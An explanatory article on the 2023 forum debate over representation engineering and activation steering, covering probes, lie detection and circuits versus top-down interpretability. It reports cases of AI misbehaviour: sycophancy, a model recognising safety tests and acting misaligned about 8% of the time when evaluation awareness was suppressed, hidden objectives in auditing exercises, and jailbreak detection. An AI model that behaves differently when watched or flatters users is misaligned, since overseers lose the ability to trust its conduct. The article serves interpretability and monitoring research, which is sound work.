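# The Alignment Forum debate on representation engineering and contrastive activation addition, late 2023

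## Steering vectors and how the debate began

Representation engineering and contrastive activation addition are related methods that use the numbers a large language model computes as it processes text. Researchers look in those numbers for a direction associated with a trait, such as honesty or flattery. They can then monitor the model by measuring how far its state lies along that direction, or change its behavior by pushing the state along it.

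Papers on the two methods came out in October and December 2023. Researchers argued about them on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on LessWrong, the larger discussion site where Alignment Forum posts also appear.

### Inside the model

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers; the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32. Both models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every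 possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation here is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In the smallest Llama 2, that list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a "direction" is an arrow in that space. A direction may not mean anything to a human, but earlier work gave reason to hope that some would. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) cites work from 2013 showing that simple arithmetic on word vectors tracks meaning. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

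The linear probe is the standard tool for finding out what activations contain. Researchers collect activations from texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and train a linear classifier on them. Training gives each entry in the activation vector a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. Probes were well known by 2023, which is one reason the newer methods met with some suspicion.

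Developers usually change a model's behaviour by finetuning, which is further training that alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. One type of finetuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they preferred. Meta used it to turn the base Llama 2 model into a chat assistant. Steering is a lighter intervention in which the researcher leaves the trained weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the model's activations while it runs.

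### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that a model's activations had two entries instead of thousands, and that a researcher wanted to find a direction for flattery. The researcher writes some contrast pairs, each made of two inputs that differ only in the trait of interest. For example, both inputs might contain the same question, with a flattering answer in one and a candid answer in the other. For the first pair, the model's activations are (3,1) for the flattering input and (1,1) for the candid one. For the second pair, they are (4,2) and (2,0).

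Subtracting candid from flattering gives (2,0) for the first pair and (2,2) for the second. Their average, called the mean difference, is (2,1) and can serve directly as a steering vector.

Suppose the model is processing a new text and its activation is (0,1). Adding the vector gives (2,2), which moves the activation towards flattery, and subtracting it gives (-2,0), which moves it away. The researcher can also scale the vector before adding it. Doubling it, for example, gives (0,1) + 2 × (2,1) = (4,3). The later layers then process the altered activation just as they would have processed the original.

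The same vector serves for reading. Here the researcher takes the dot product of an activation with the vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For (0,1) that is 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1. A single score means little until it stands beside others:

| Activation | Where it comes from | Dot product with (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | flattering, first pair | 7 |
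| (4,2) | flattering, second pair | 10 |
| (1,1) | candid, first pair | 3 |
| (2,0) | candid, second pair | 4 |
| (0,1) | new text | 1 |
| (2,2) | new text, vector added | 6 |
| (-2,0) | new text, vector subtracted | -4 |

A cut-off at 5 separates the flattering examples from the candid ones, and the new text falls on the candid side. So the steering vector plus a cut-off is already a linear classifier. Adding the vector once to any activation raises its score by 2² + 1² = 5. In general, adding a vector v with multiplier m raises the score by m times the squared length of v.

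Many directions other than (2,1) also sort the four examples correctly. The direction (1,0), which uses only the first entry, gives 3 and 4 for the flattering texts and 1 and 2 for the candid ones, so it works just as well as a detector. As a steering vector it would behave differently, because it leaves the second entry unchanged. A direction that is good for detection may not be good for steering, and much of the later argument about probes concerns this difference.

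The second entry also complicates the result. It is the same across the first pair but differs by 2 across the second. If it stands for something irrelevant, such as the length of the answer, the vector includes some length along with the flattery. A researcher who had used only the second pair would have got (2,2), which includes twice as much length. Averaging over many pairs shrinks chance differences like this, but not a difference that runs through the whole dataset. If the flattering answers are always longer, even ten thousand pairs will give a vector for flattery and length together.

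### Steering before October 2023

The technique reached the forums some months before the debate began. vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a programmer's later walkthrough of these methods, dates the work on steering GPT-2-XL to May 2023. Alex Turner, then an independent researcher, did that work with collaborators at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anthropic and elsewhere. In August they turned their forum posts into a paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which calls the technique activation addition. Researchers run the model on the prompt "Love", record the activations at some layer, and do the same for "Hate". They then subtract the second set of activations from the first, scale the difference, and add it to the model's activations while it processes an unrelated prompt. This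 shifts the output towards love.

Activation addition needs only a single pair of prompts and no training, so it was quick to try and took little compute. But the vector could also pick up any other difference between the two prompts, as in the example above. Turner and colleagues said they wanted such a tool because prompting and finetuning do not fully bring out what a model can do, an argument that came up again in the later dispute over finetuning.

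Also in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention. According to Zou and colleagues, Li's group focused on directions that causally influence the model's outputs, and edited activations to make its answers more truthful.

Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, began working on the subject that summer in the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored her. She wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, she argued that human feedback was partly to blame, because raters' approval is a better guide to what people like than to what is true.

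Rimsky's vector came from an Anthropic dataset of multiple-choice questions. In one of them, a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science argues that private firms have too much influence over research on language processing, then asks whether the model agrees. The two versions of the text are identical except for the final letter, which stands for "Agree" in the sycophantic version and "Disagree" in the other. She ran Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base model on both versions, recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 29, and averaged the differences over 5,000 randomly chosen pairs. This took about half an hour on one graphics processor. Adding the vector lowered the model's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised them. Further posts included one on 9 August that moved from the base model to one trained with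 human feedback.

This was a more careful way to build a vector than subtracting "Hate" from "Love". Averaging over five thousand pairs cancels out many incidental differences, and there are few to begin with because the two long texts in each pair differ only by one letter at the end. The December paper would present essentially this method under the name contrastive activation addition.

### From the first preprint to the January replies

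Zou and colleagues posted their preprint on 2 October 2023. It has 21 authors from nine institutions. Andy Zou, the lead author, was at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Dan Hendrycks, also at the center, is listed last. The group named the area representation engineering and introduced linear artificial tomography, a method for finding the direction that represents a concept. They distinguished their work from Turner's by aiming to learn from reading activations as well as from changing them. Their applications ranged from honesty and power-seeking to emotion, bias and memorised text.

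The center's AI Safety Newsletter (2023) featured the paper on 4 October. The next day, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2023) posted *Towards Monosemanticity* on LessWrong, presenting very different work from Anthropic that used a sparse autoencoder to split a small model's activations into many separate features without anyone specifying them in advance. Within four days, the same readers could compare two programs for understanding language models. Representation engineering started from concepts that people already care about, while Anthropic's work started from the model's smallest parts.

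The debate was spread across several venues. Part of it took place in the comments on a post about another subject, *Coup probes trained off-policy* (Roger, 2023), published on 17 November. In the post, Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, proposed using plain linear probes as alarms for catastrophic behaviour by a model. A reader asked how this differed from representation engineering, and the discussion turned to whether Zou's method was anything more than training probes on a particular kind of dataset. Zou, who had no LessWrong account, replied through someone else's. He accepted probes as one technique within representation engineering, but maintained that ordinary probes often generalise badly and are ineffective for controlling a model.

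Rimsky's group posted its preprint on contrastive activation addition on 9 December. The forum version, *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), came out on 2 January 2024. Hubinger and Turner were co-authors, so the paper connected Rimsky's sycophancy work with the line of research that had begun with GPT-2-XL.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large blog readership, explained Zou's paper to a general audience in *The Road To Honest AI* (2024), a post on Astral Codex Ten that also covered a second paper, on detecting lies without access to a model's internals. A podcast released an audio version on 14 January. Alexander was impressed, but Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Roger's at Redwood, was less so. He replied in a comment on the blog and then in a forum post, *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*,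 which argued that Alexander had considerably overstated how much Zou's paper added to linear probes. Greenblatt still thought top-down methods of this kind could prove highly useful.

### The three disputes

The participants first disagreed about the right level of explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *Representation Engineering*, a short public summary, contrasts its "top-down" method with approaches that work upwards from the connections between individual nodes. Those approaches belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its features and the circuits that connect them. Zou and colleagues doubted that circuits could ever explain a network fully. The other side questioned whether anyone can rely on a direction without knowing the mechanism that produces it.

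In the two-dimensional example, a score of 1 means that an activation is on the candid side of a line determined by four examples. Alexander was ready to treat an honesty direction in a real model as a makeshift lie detector. Greenblatt suspected that it detects the presence of lying somewhere in the text, rather than whether the model is about to lie.

The last dispute is about what steering adds in practice, since anyone can prompt a model not to flatter and a developer can finetune against flattery. Panickssery and colleagues reported that their vector outperformed finetuning and prompts containing a few examples, and that it brought further benefits when combined with them. Readers of the forum post wanted to know whether the prompts were any good, and whether the evidence for added benefits covered reducing sycophancy or only increasing it.

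## The case for top-down transparency and the case for circuits

### The top-down argument

Zou and colleagues took their argument from a dispute in neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, holds that cognition comes from connections between individual neurons, so explaining it means tracing circuits. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, holds that cognition should be studied through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues put mechanistic interpretability on the Sherringtonian side. They wrote that it had explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones, and that machine learning did not yet have a Hopfieldian counterpart.

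They also drew on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist P. W. Anderson described how complex phenomena are hard to explain from the bottom up. In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* (2024), Zou gave the example of the ideal gas law, which uses pressure, volume and temperature to predict the state of a gas without anyone having to track the chaotic motion of its particles. An appendix to the 2023 paper makes a similar point about control. Changing one small mechanism in a complex system can have diffuse, unexpected effects elsewhere, so safety engineers commonly work from the top down.

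The gas law is a weaker example than it looks, because physicists can derive it from the behaviour of the particles and so know why it holds and roughly when it fails. Nobody can yet derive an honesty direction from the workings of a model, so its users have to find out by experiment where it stops working. In the appendix, which is milder than the main text, Zou and colleagues grant that representations can in principle be derived from interactions among neurons, and they call for research at both levels.

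Their practical complaint was that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, later gave the example of DeepMind researchers who spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They found a group of components that seemed to produce the answers, but those components performed worse when the question format changed slightly.

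### Networks that survive losing a layer

Zou and colleagues went further and wrote that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully "even in principle". Their main evidence was a 2016 study in which Andreas Veit and colleagues removed entire layers from residual networks and found that the networks still worked surprisingly well. Residual networks, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum, and later work found similar properties in language models. Zou and colleagues called these findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account, and Hendrycks and Hiscott still considered this a strong argument in 2025.

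Redundancy shows that no single layer is necessary, but it doesn't follow that layers and their parts are the wrong things to study. Suppose that three layers each add 2 to a score, and that the model answers "yes" when the total is above 3. The full network reaches 6. Removing any one layer leaves 4, so the answer is still "yes". A complete circuit diagram of this network would list the three contributions and the threshold, which explain why the answer doesn't change. It would also predict that removing two layers, which leaves 2, changes the answer.

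Thomas McGrath and others call the effect "self-repair" in the title of one of the language-model papers that Zou and colleagues cite. Three of McGrath's co-authors, Matthew Rahtz, János Kramár and Vladimir Mikulik, also worked on the Chinchilla circuit analysis, and both preprints date from July 2023. The three evidently did not think that self-repair ruled out circuit analysis.

Redundancy makes circuits harder to find, because researchers often identify a component's role by deleting it and seeing what breaks, and a backup can hide the damage. Redundancy also makes the eventual explanation longer. These are good reasons to doubt that circuit analysis will be easy, but Zou and colleagues made a stronger claim.

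### Finding a direction with LAT

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) starts with designing a stimulus and a task. To find a direction for utility, meaning roughly how good a situation is for the person in it, Zou and colleagues took short scenarios from an ethics dataset and placed each in a template that prompts the model to consider the happiness in the scenario and ends with the opening of an answer, "The happiness of the scenario is". Without the template, accuracy fell sharply. For processes such as lying or power-seeking, which they call functions, they gave the model the same material under two opposing instructions. For power-seeking, they instructed it to play either an ambitious, power-seeking person or a docile, power-averse one.

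Next they recorded activations. For a concept, they usually used the last token of the template, where the model is about to complete the sentence, though the token that names the concept is an alternative. For a function, they used every token of the response, because the model has to keep up the behaviour throughout.

They then paired the activations, subtracted one from the other in each pair, rescaled the differences to a common length and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. That line is the reading vector. Typically, 5 to 128 pairs were enough.

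PCA replaces simple averaging here because the pairs are unlabelled. If nobody knows which scenario in each pair is happier, the differences point both ways at random and their average shrinks towards zero. PCA can still find the line they share, and it needs them to point both ways. In the flattery example, leaving out the rescaling, the two differences are (2,0) and (2,2). PCA first subtracts their average, (2,1), which removes the shared flattery and leaves (0,-1) and (0,1), which vary only in the irrelevant second entry. If the second difference is reversed, the two become (2,0) and (-2,-2). Subtracting their average, (0,-1), leaves (2,1) and (-2,-1), which lie on the same line as the mean of the original differences. This is presumably why Zou and colleagues reversed every other difference when they studied functions, where they did know the order.

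To score a new text, they normalised its activation in the same way and took the dot product with the reading vector.

The procedure uses labels at two points, although the group describes it as unsupervised. PCA doesn't indicate which end of a line means "happy", so the researchers used labelled examples to fix the sign. They also used labelled examples to choose the layer, for example 25 validation pairs for probability and risk. With functions, the opposing instructions serve much the same purpose as labels. The paper acknowledges that, with small samples, the first component captures a superficial feature of the examples in a small fraction of runs, and accuracy then drops well below the average.

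### Three ways to control a model

The simplest way to control the model is to add the reading vector to its activations at chosen layers. This applies the same change to every input, which Zou and colleagues saw as a weakness. Their second method computes a new contrast vector for each input. The model processes the input under two opposing prompts, and the researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other and adds the result. Because changing an early layer alters what later layers receive, they started at the earliest layer and recomputed the vector at each step. This method had a stronger effect but required more than three times the computing power of an ordinary run.

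Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, moves that cost into training. The researchers attach small trainable matrices, called adapters, to the model's attention weights. For each training text they compute a target:

target activation = original activation + α × contrast vector + β × reading vector

They then train the adapters until the model's activations come close to the target. In the honesty experiments they set α to 5 and β to 0, so they didn't use the reading vector. Training took 40 to 80 steps, and afterwards they could merge the adapters into the weights, so running the model took no extra compute. LoRRA is therefore a form of finetuning that trains toward target activations instead of target text. This blurs the distinction between steering and finetuning that much of the later argument relied on.

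Zou and colleagues tested LoRRA on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores a model's conduct in text-based games. Steering the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model away from immorality and power-seeking lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward hardly changed. Steering it the other way raised immorality to 110.0 but power only to 108.0. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering towards immorality and power-seeking barely changed either score.

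### Four kinds of test

Since a direction that sorts examples well may still be useless for steering, Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of experiment.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Classifies new examples with the direction | The direction tracks the concept |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the direction and observes the output | Changing this activity changes behaviour |
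| Termination | Removes activity along the direction and looks for lost performance | The model needs this activity |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only this activity | This activity is enough |

For termination, the researcher subtracts from each activation *a* its component along the direction *v*, which is (*a*·*v* / |*v*|²)*v*. The activation's dot product with *v* is then zero.

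The group ran the first three tests on utility and compared five ways of obtaining a direction. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, classified best, but adding its direction hardly changed the model's output. A vector made by subtracting "Hate" from "Love" did well at classifying and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA and a clustering method did well on all three tests. The mean difference between labelled examples, the method contrastive activation addition would use two months later, did best overall.

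In the manipulation test, the researchers cut 250 scenarios off in the middle, had the model continue each one under positive and negative steering, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. A vector built from "Love" and "Hate" should pass that test whether or not the model uses it to judge utility. Redundancy, the group's main evidence against circuits, also weakens its termination test. If a network can make up for a missing layer, it may also make up for a missing direction, so a direction the model normally uses can still fail the test.

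### The case for circuits

To trace circuits, researchers first need parts they can understand, but single neurons often looked unsuitable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* examined a small one-layer language model and, by Cammarata's account, scored its median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

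Anthropic's remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of features drawn from a much longer list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it, whereas LAT starts with a named concept. One feature in the 512-neuron model stood for God, according to *The Story So Far*, a later Astral Codex Ten post.

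One forum reader, comparing the two October papers, welcomed Anthropic's progress on superposition but thought Zou's paper more promising for manipulating models. The reader also shared a social-media post in which mechanistic interpretability was likened to cell microbiology at a time when the field needed neuroimaging. (Zou and colleagues make a similar comparison, with MRI scans, in their public summary.) The reader added that Anthropic still had to make its method work on large models and turn a microscopic understanding into a macroscopic one, and Zou's group would have agreed on both points.

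*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include researchers at Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raises the main objections to working from chosen concepts, though it directs them at probes. A probe needs carefully chosen data for a concept that someone has already defined, and it may detect something that only correlates with that concept rather than a variable the model uses. The first objection applies fully to contrast pairs, because a thousand pairs about flattery will not reveal a goal that nobody suspected. The manipulation test partly answers the second by showing that a direction has effects, but it does not show how the model computes that direction.

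An auditing exercise described in *AI Safety at the Frontier*'s paper highlights for March 2025 gives the first objection some support. Researchers asked teams to find a model's hidden objective. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analyzing the training data and sparse-autoencoder features worked best, while keyword searches required knowing what to look for. But a team without sparse autoencoders also found the objective, using the training data and unrestricted sampling from the model. A team with only ordinary access to the model failed.

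Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show what a circuit can add about mechanism in *Circuits Updates*, an Anthropic research note. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm. They traced the fall to attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Features that detect harm interacted with features for refusal, and the model then attended less to the correct answer. Subtracting a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

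A vector made from harmful and harmless prompts might also have raised accuracy, but it would not have shown where in the computation the correct answer was lost. Still, steering was the intervention that confirmed the circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders under test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the test prompts used kinds of jailbreak (a trick to get round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. They expected sparse autoencoders to do better than linear probes on these, because a detector built on a few meaningful features should rely less on spurious patterns in the training data. But linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Detectors using about 20 sparse-autoencoder features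 fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These too did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on the method but kept it as a tool. It had helped them notice, for example, that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reports similar results for spurious correlations with simpler methods, and found no consistent advantage from adding sparse autoencoders to a set of standard probes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered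 only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cited the DeepMind results in an essay attacking mechanistic interpretability more broadly. The essay calls the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommends representation engineering instead, the subject of Zou's 2023 paper, which Hendrycks co-wrote. Two of the five disappointments the essay lists, saliency maps and feature visualisation, are methods that Zou's paper had listed separately from mechanistic interpretability, so they are weak evidence against circuits.

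The essay's more interesting argument is that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to understand will leave out the unusual cases where danger often lies. This is a fair objection to trying to explain a whole model, but it has less force against an account of one behaviour, such as Goel's. It also applies to representation engineering, since an honesty vector for the smallest Llama 2 reduces honesty to 4,096 numbers and doesn't explain unusual cases either.

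On LessWrong, the thread *SAE vs. RepE* took up the essay. The opening post asked why both methods could not be valuable. One reply listed known faults of sparse autoencoders, including that they find different features when trained from a different random starting state, but its author still hoped that some unsupervised method would find all of a model's features. That hope does not depend on sparse autoencoders succeeding. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and should study neurons directly. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons' responses have one main job. Cammarata's essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the failures of sparse autoencoders are weak evidence about whether circuits can be understood.

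### How far the two camps have converged

The two approaches have moved much closer together in the tools they use. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for GPT-2-XL. A single feature for anger worked better than the existing anger vector, though results for a vector about weddings were mixed. Zou said in 2024 that combining the two approaches could be interesting, and complained that interpretability work on small models was having little effect on how people monitor and control real ones.

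DeepMind's team later adopted much the same standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. One of their examples came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on the company's existing tests but had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda put this first among the cases that had influenced the change, so activation steering by one circuits group helped turn another leading circuits group away from full reverse-engineering.

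On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help safety within 18 months, and to describing models "at different levels of abstraction". Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour and the worry that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If they do, monitors that read activations directly become more important, and such monitors were a central aim of Zou's paper.

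Anthropic's newer reading tools also resemble LAT more than a circuit diagram. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which applies one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Unlike LAT, it does not need contrast pairs for each concept, which partly addresses the complaint that top-down methods find only what their users thought to look for.

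The two camps still disagree about whether to try to explain a whole network from its parts. DeepMind and Anthropic have moved effort away from that goal, while Cammarata considers it more realistic than before. The idea has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

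## Whether an honesty direction detects or controls lying

A model is truthful if what it says is true and honest if it says what it believes, so a model that states a false belief is honest but not truthful. To catch a lie, a detector has to compare what the model says with what it believes. Zou and colleagues hoped to find the belief in the model's activations.

### The lie detector

"Representation Engineering" gave a model true statements about the world, each once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) then produced a reading vector from the differences in activations. On new examples, the vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy.

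That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the statements were true under both instructions, so the examples contained no lies. The result shows that the activations reflect the instruction while the model processes the statement, but not that they can be used to detect a falsehood the model produces without being told to.

The group then tried the vector on cases where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to. They asked Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, and it admitted copying. When asked what it would tell the police if it had killed someone and didn't want to get caught, it claimed self-defence. Scans of the first 40 tokens of each answer showed much more dishonest activity in the second. But the two scenarios differ in many ways besides honesty, and those differences could also explain the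 result.

The detector reverses the sign of the honesty score at each token and sums the results over the 20 middle layers. In the main example, a student with a D- has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model said it would report the D-, yet the detector responded slightly at that point. The model's probabilities for the grade were 39.8% for D, 37.3% for C, 11.6% for B and 11.3% for A, so it had come close to giving a false one. With the added detail that the student had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded more strongly.

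The detector also responded to the words "say that I did better" in the honest answer, where they were part of a sentence rejecting the temptation to lie. Zou and colleagues concluded that it detects thinking about lying as well as lying itself. Their immorality indicator similarly responded to "use the gun" in harmless text, and they warned that it may not reliably track intent. They left a full evaluation of the lie detector to later research, so the paper gives no rate of missed lies or false alarms.

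### Reading the truth from activations

Zou and colleagues had more systematic evidence from TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. In its hardest multiple-choice version, the standard score is how often the model assigns the highest probability to the correct answer. They compared this with two other scores. For the first, they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness using one of seven phrases, which they converted to numbers. For the second, they used LAT to score the model's activations as it processed each answer.

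The LAT direction came from three small sets of other material: 50 questions from another benchmark, five examples written by a Llama 2 model, and six sample questions paired with false answers. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 2 chat models of three sizes answered correctly.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Model rates the answers | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
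| LAT, benchmark questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

LAT extracted more information from the activations than the standard score indicated. But for the largest model, asking it for ratings closed almost three-quarters of the gap between the standard score and the best LAT score. For the 13B model, one of the LAT directions did slightly worse than asking. The case for reading activations is clearest for the 7B model, where asking hardly helped.

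An appendix shows that LAT's accuracy also depends on which token's activation researchers read. The group added a hint to the prompt, in which the user said they thought the answer was low or high. The accuracy of the 13B model's own ratings fell from 50.3% to 39.5%. LAT's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 49.7% to 37.8%, when the group read the last token as usual. When they read the token "truth" in the prompt instead, accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.2%.

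A plausible explanation is that the last token, just before the model's verdict, reflects the coming answer as well as any underlying judgment. If so, LAT partly picks up what the model is about to say, which a lie detector must distinguish from what the model believes.

### Does a wrong answer make the model a liar?

Zou and colleagues attributed the low standard scores largely to the model "knowingly" departing from its own concept of truthfulness, which they called dishonesty. They also suggested that larger models may be less honest, because the standard score did not improve with size the way the ratings did.

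However, the standard score only measures which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, and a popular misconception can be very probable because people often repeat it. A larger model may simply be better at predicting what people write. For the wrong answer to be a lie, the model would have to represent the truth and still select a falsehood. A direction that separates true answers from false ones shows that the model contains the relevant information, but not that it used that information when answering.

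Information can be easy to find in a model's activations, so finding it doesn't show that someone has found what the model believes. In *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 project that Hendrycks mentored, even random directions in later layers identified the more pleasant of two scenarios about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Alexander drew a stronger conclusion in the Astral Codex Ten essay. Alexander wrote that whether "hallucinating" models are lying had seemed a philosophical question, but researchers could now check the honesty vector: "Turns out they're lying". Alexander's evidence was that the vector's honesty signal went down "whenever" models made things up. Zou and colleagues did observe their detector responding to hallucinations, deliberate falsehoods and misleading statements, but they gave examples and did not count how often it did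 so, which doesn't support "whenever".

Even if the correlation were perfect, hallucinations might be lies, or the detector might respond to something lies and hallucinations share, such as low confidence in the words being produced. The exam example fits the second explanation well, since the model was almost evenly split between C and D when the detector responded to its honest answer. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need cases where a model states a falsehood it confidently believes, because a real lie detector should not respond to those.

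Alexander raised this kind of doubt about a different vector, "power-seeking", asking whether turning it up makes a model seek power or merely mention it. *The Story So Far*, a later post on the same blog, is more cautious about reading thoughts with a linear probe, describing it as "at best" a primitive lie detector.

### Making the model more honest

If the honesty direction has a causal role, adding or subtracting it should change the model's output. Zou and colleagues asked a model for the world's highest mountain, and it answered Everest. When they subtracted the honesty direction, its answer placed the mountain in the United States. When they told the model to lie but added the direction, it answered Everest again.

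For a larger test, they returned to TruthfulQA and the standard score. They built the controls from two prompts, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". To avoid leaking test questions, they used unrelated instruction data for the reading vector and for LoRRA, which finetunes small adapters. All four control methods raised the model's score, which prompting it to be truthful had not done.

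| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| LAT reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points comes from the contrast vector. Neither that method nor LoRRA used the LAT reading vector here, so the two best results provide little evidence about whether LAT had found a direction for honesty.

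The reading vector raised the 13B model's score by 6.5 points and the 7B model's by 3.1. It beat activation addition, which uses only the difference between the two prompts at their last token, by 3.6 points in the larger model and 0.4 in the smaller. These are modest gains over activation addition, given the extra work of finding a direction with LAT. The group used a variant of activation addition that they found worked better than the original.

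A higher TruthfulQA score may not mean that a model is more honest. The questions are designed to elicit myths, so pushing the model towards a cautious, sceptical style could raise its score without affecting whether it says what it believes. LoRRA also improved the 13B model's accuracy on ordinary question-answering benchmarks, which suggests that it changed more than how the model handled myths, but those benchmarks still measure truthfulness rather than honesty.

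Steering may also unintentionally change other behaviour, which a single honesty score would miss. *SteeringSafety* (2025) benchmarks these side effects. It includes five steering methods in one codebase, so researchers can compare how well each method achieves its aim with how much it affects other behaviour.

### Is LAT just a linear probe?

In the November 2023 thread, Roger described LAT as ordinary probe training with a particular kind of dataset and a slightly fancier loss (the quantity that training minimises). He thought it might work better in practice but was not fundamentally different. Zou replied that ordinary probes generalise badly and fail at control, and that LAT often needs no labels. He credited LAT's success to careful choices about the task and about which tokens to read.

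The point about labels is somewhat persuasive. LAT averaged 82% accuracy on six datasets, compared with 69% for contrast-consistent search, an earlier unsupervised method. But someone still has to build a dataset in which the concept is the main thing that varies. In *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, Greenblatt argued that building such a dataset is similar to labelling in practice, because a dataset that varies mainly in some other way will give the wrong direction.

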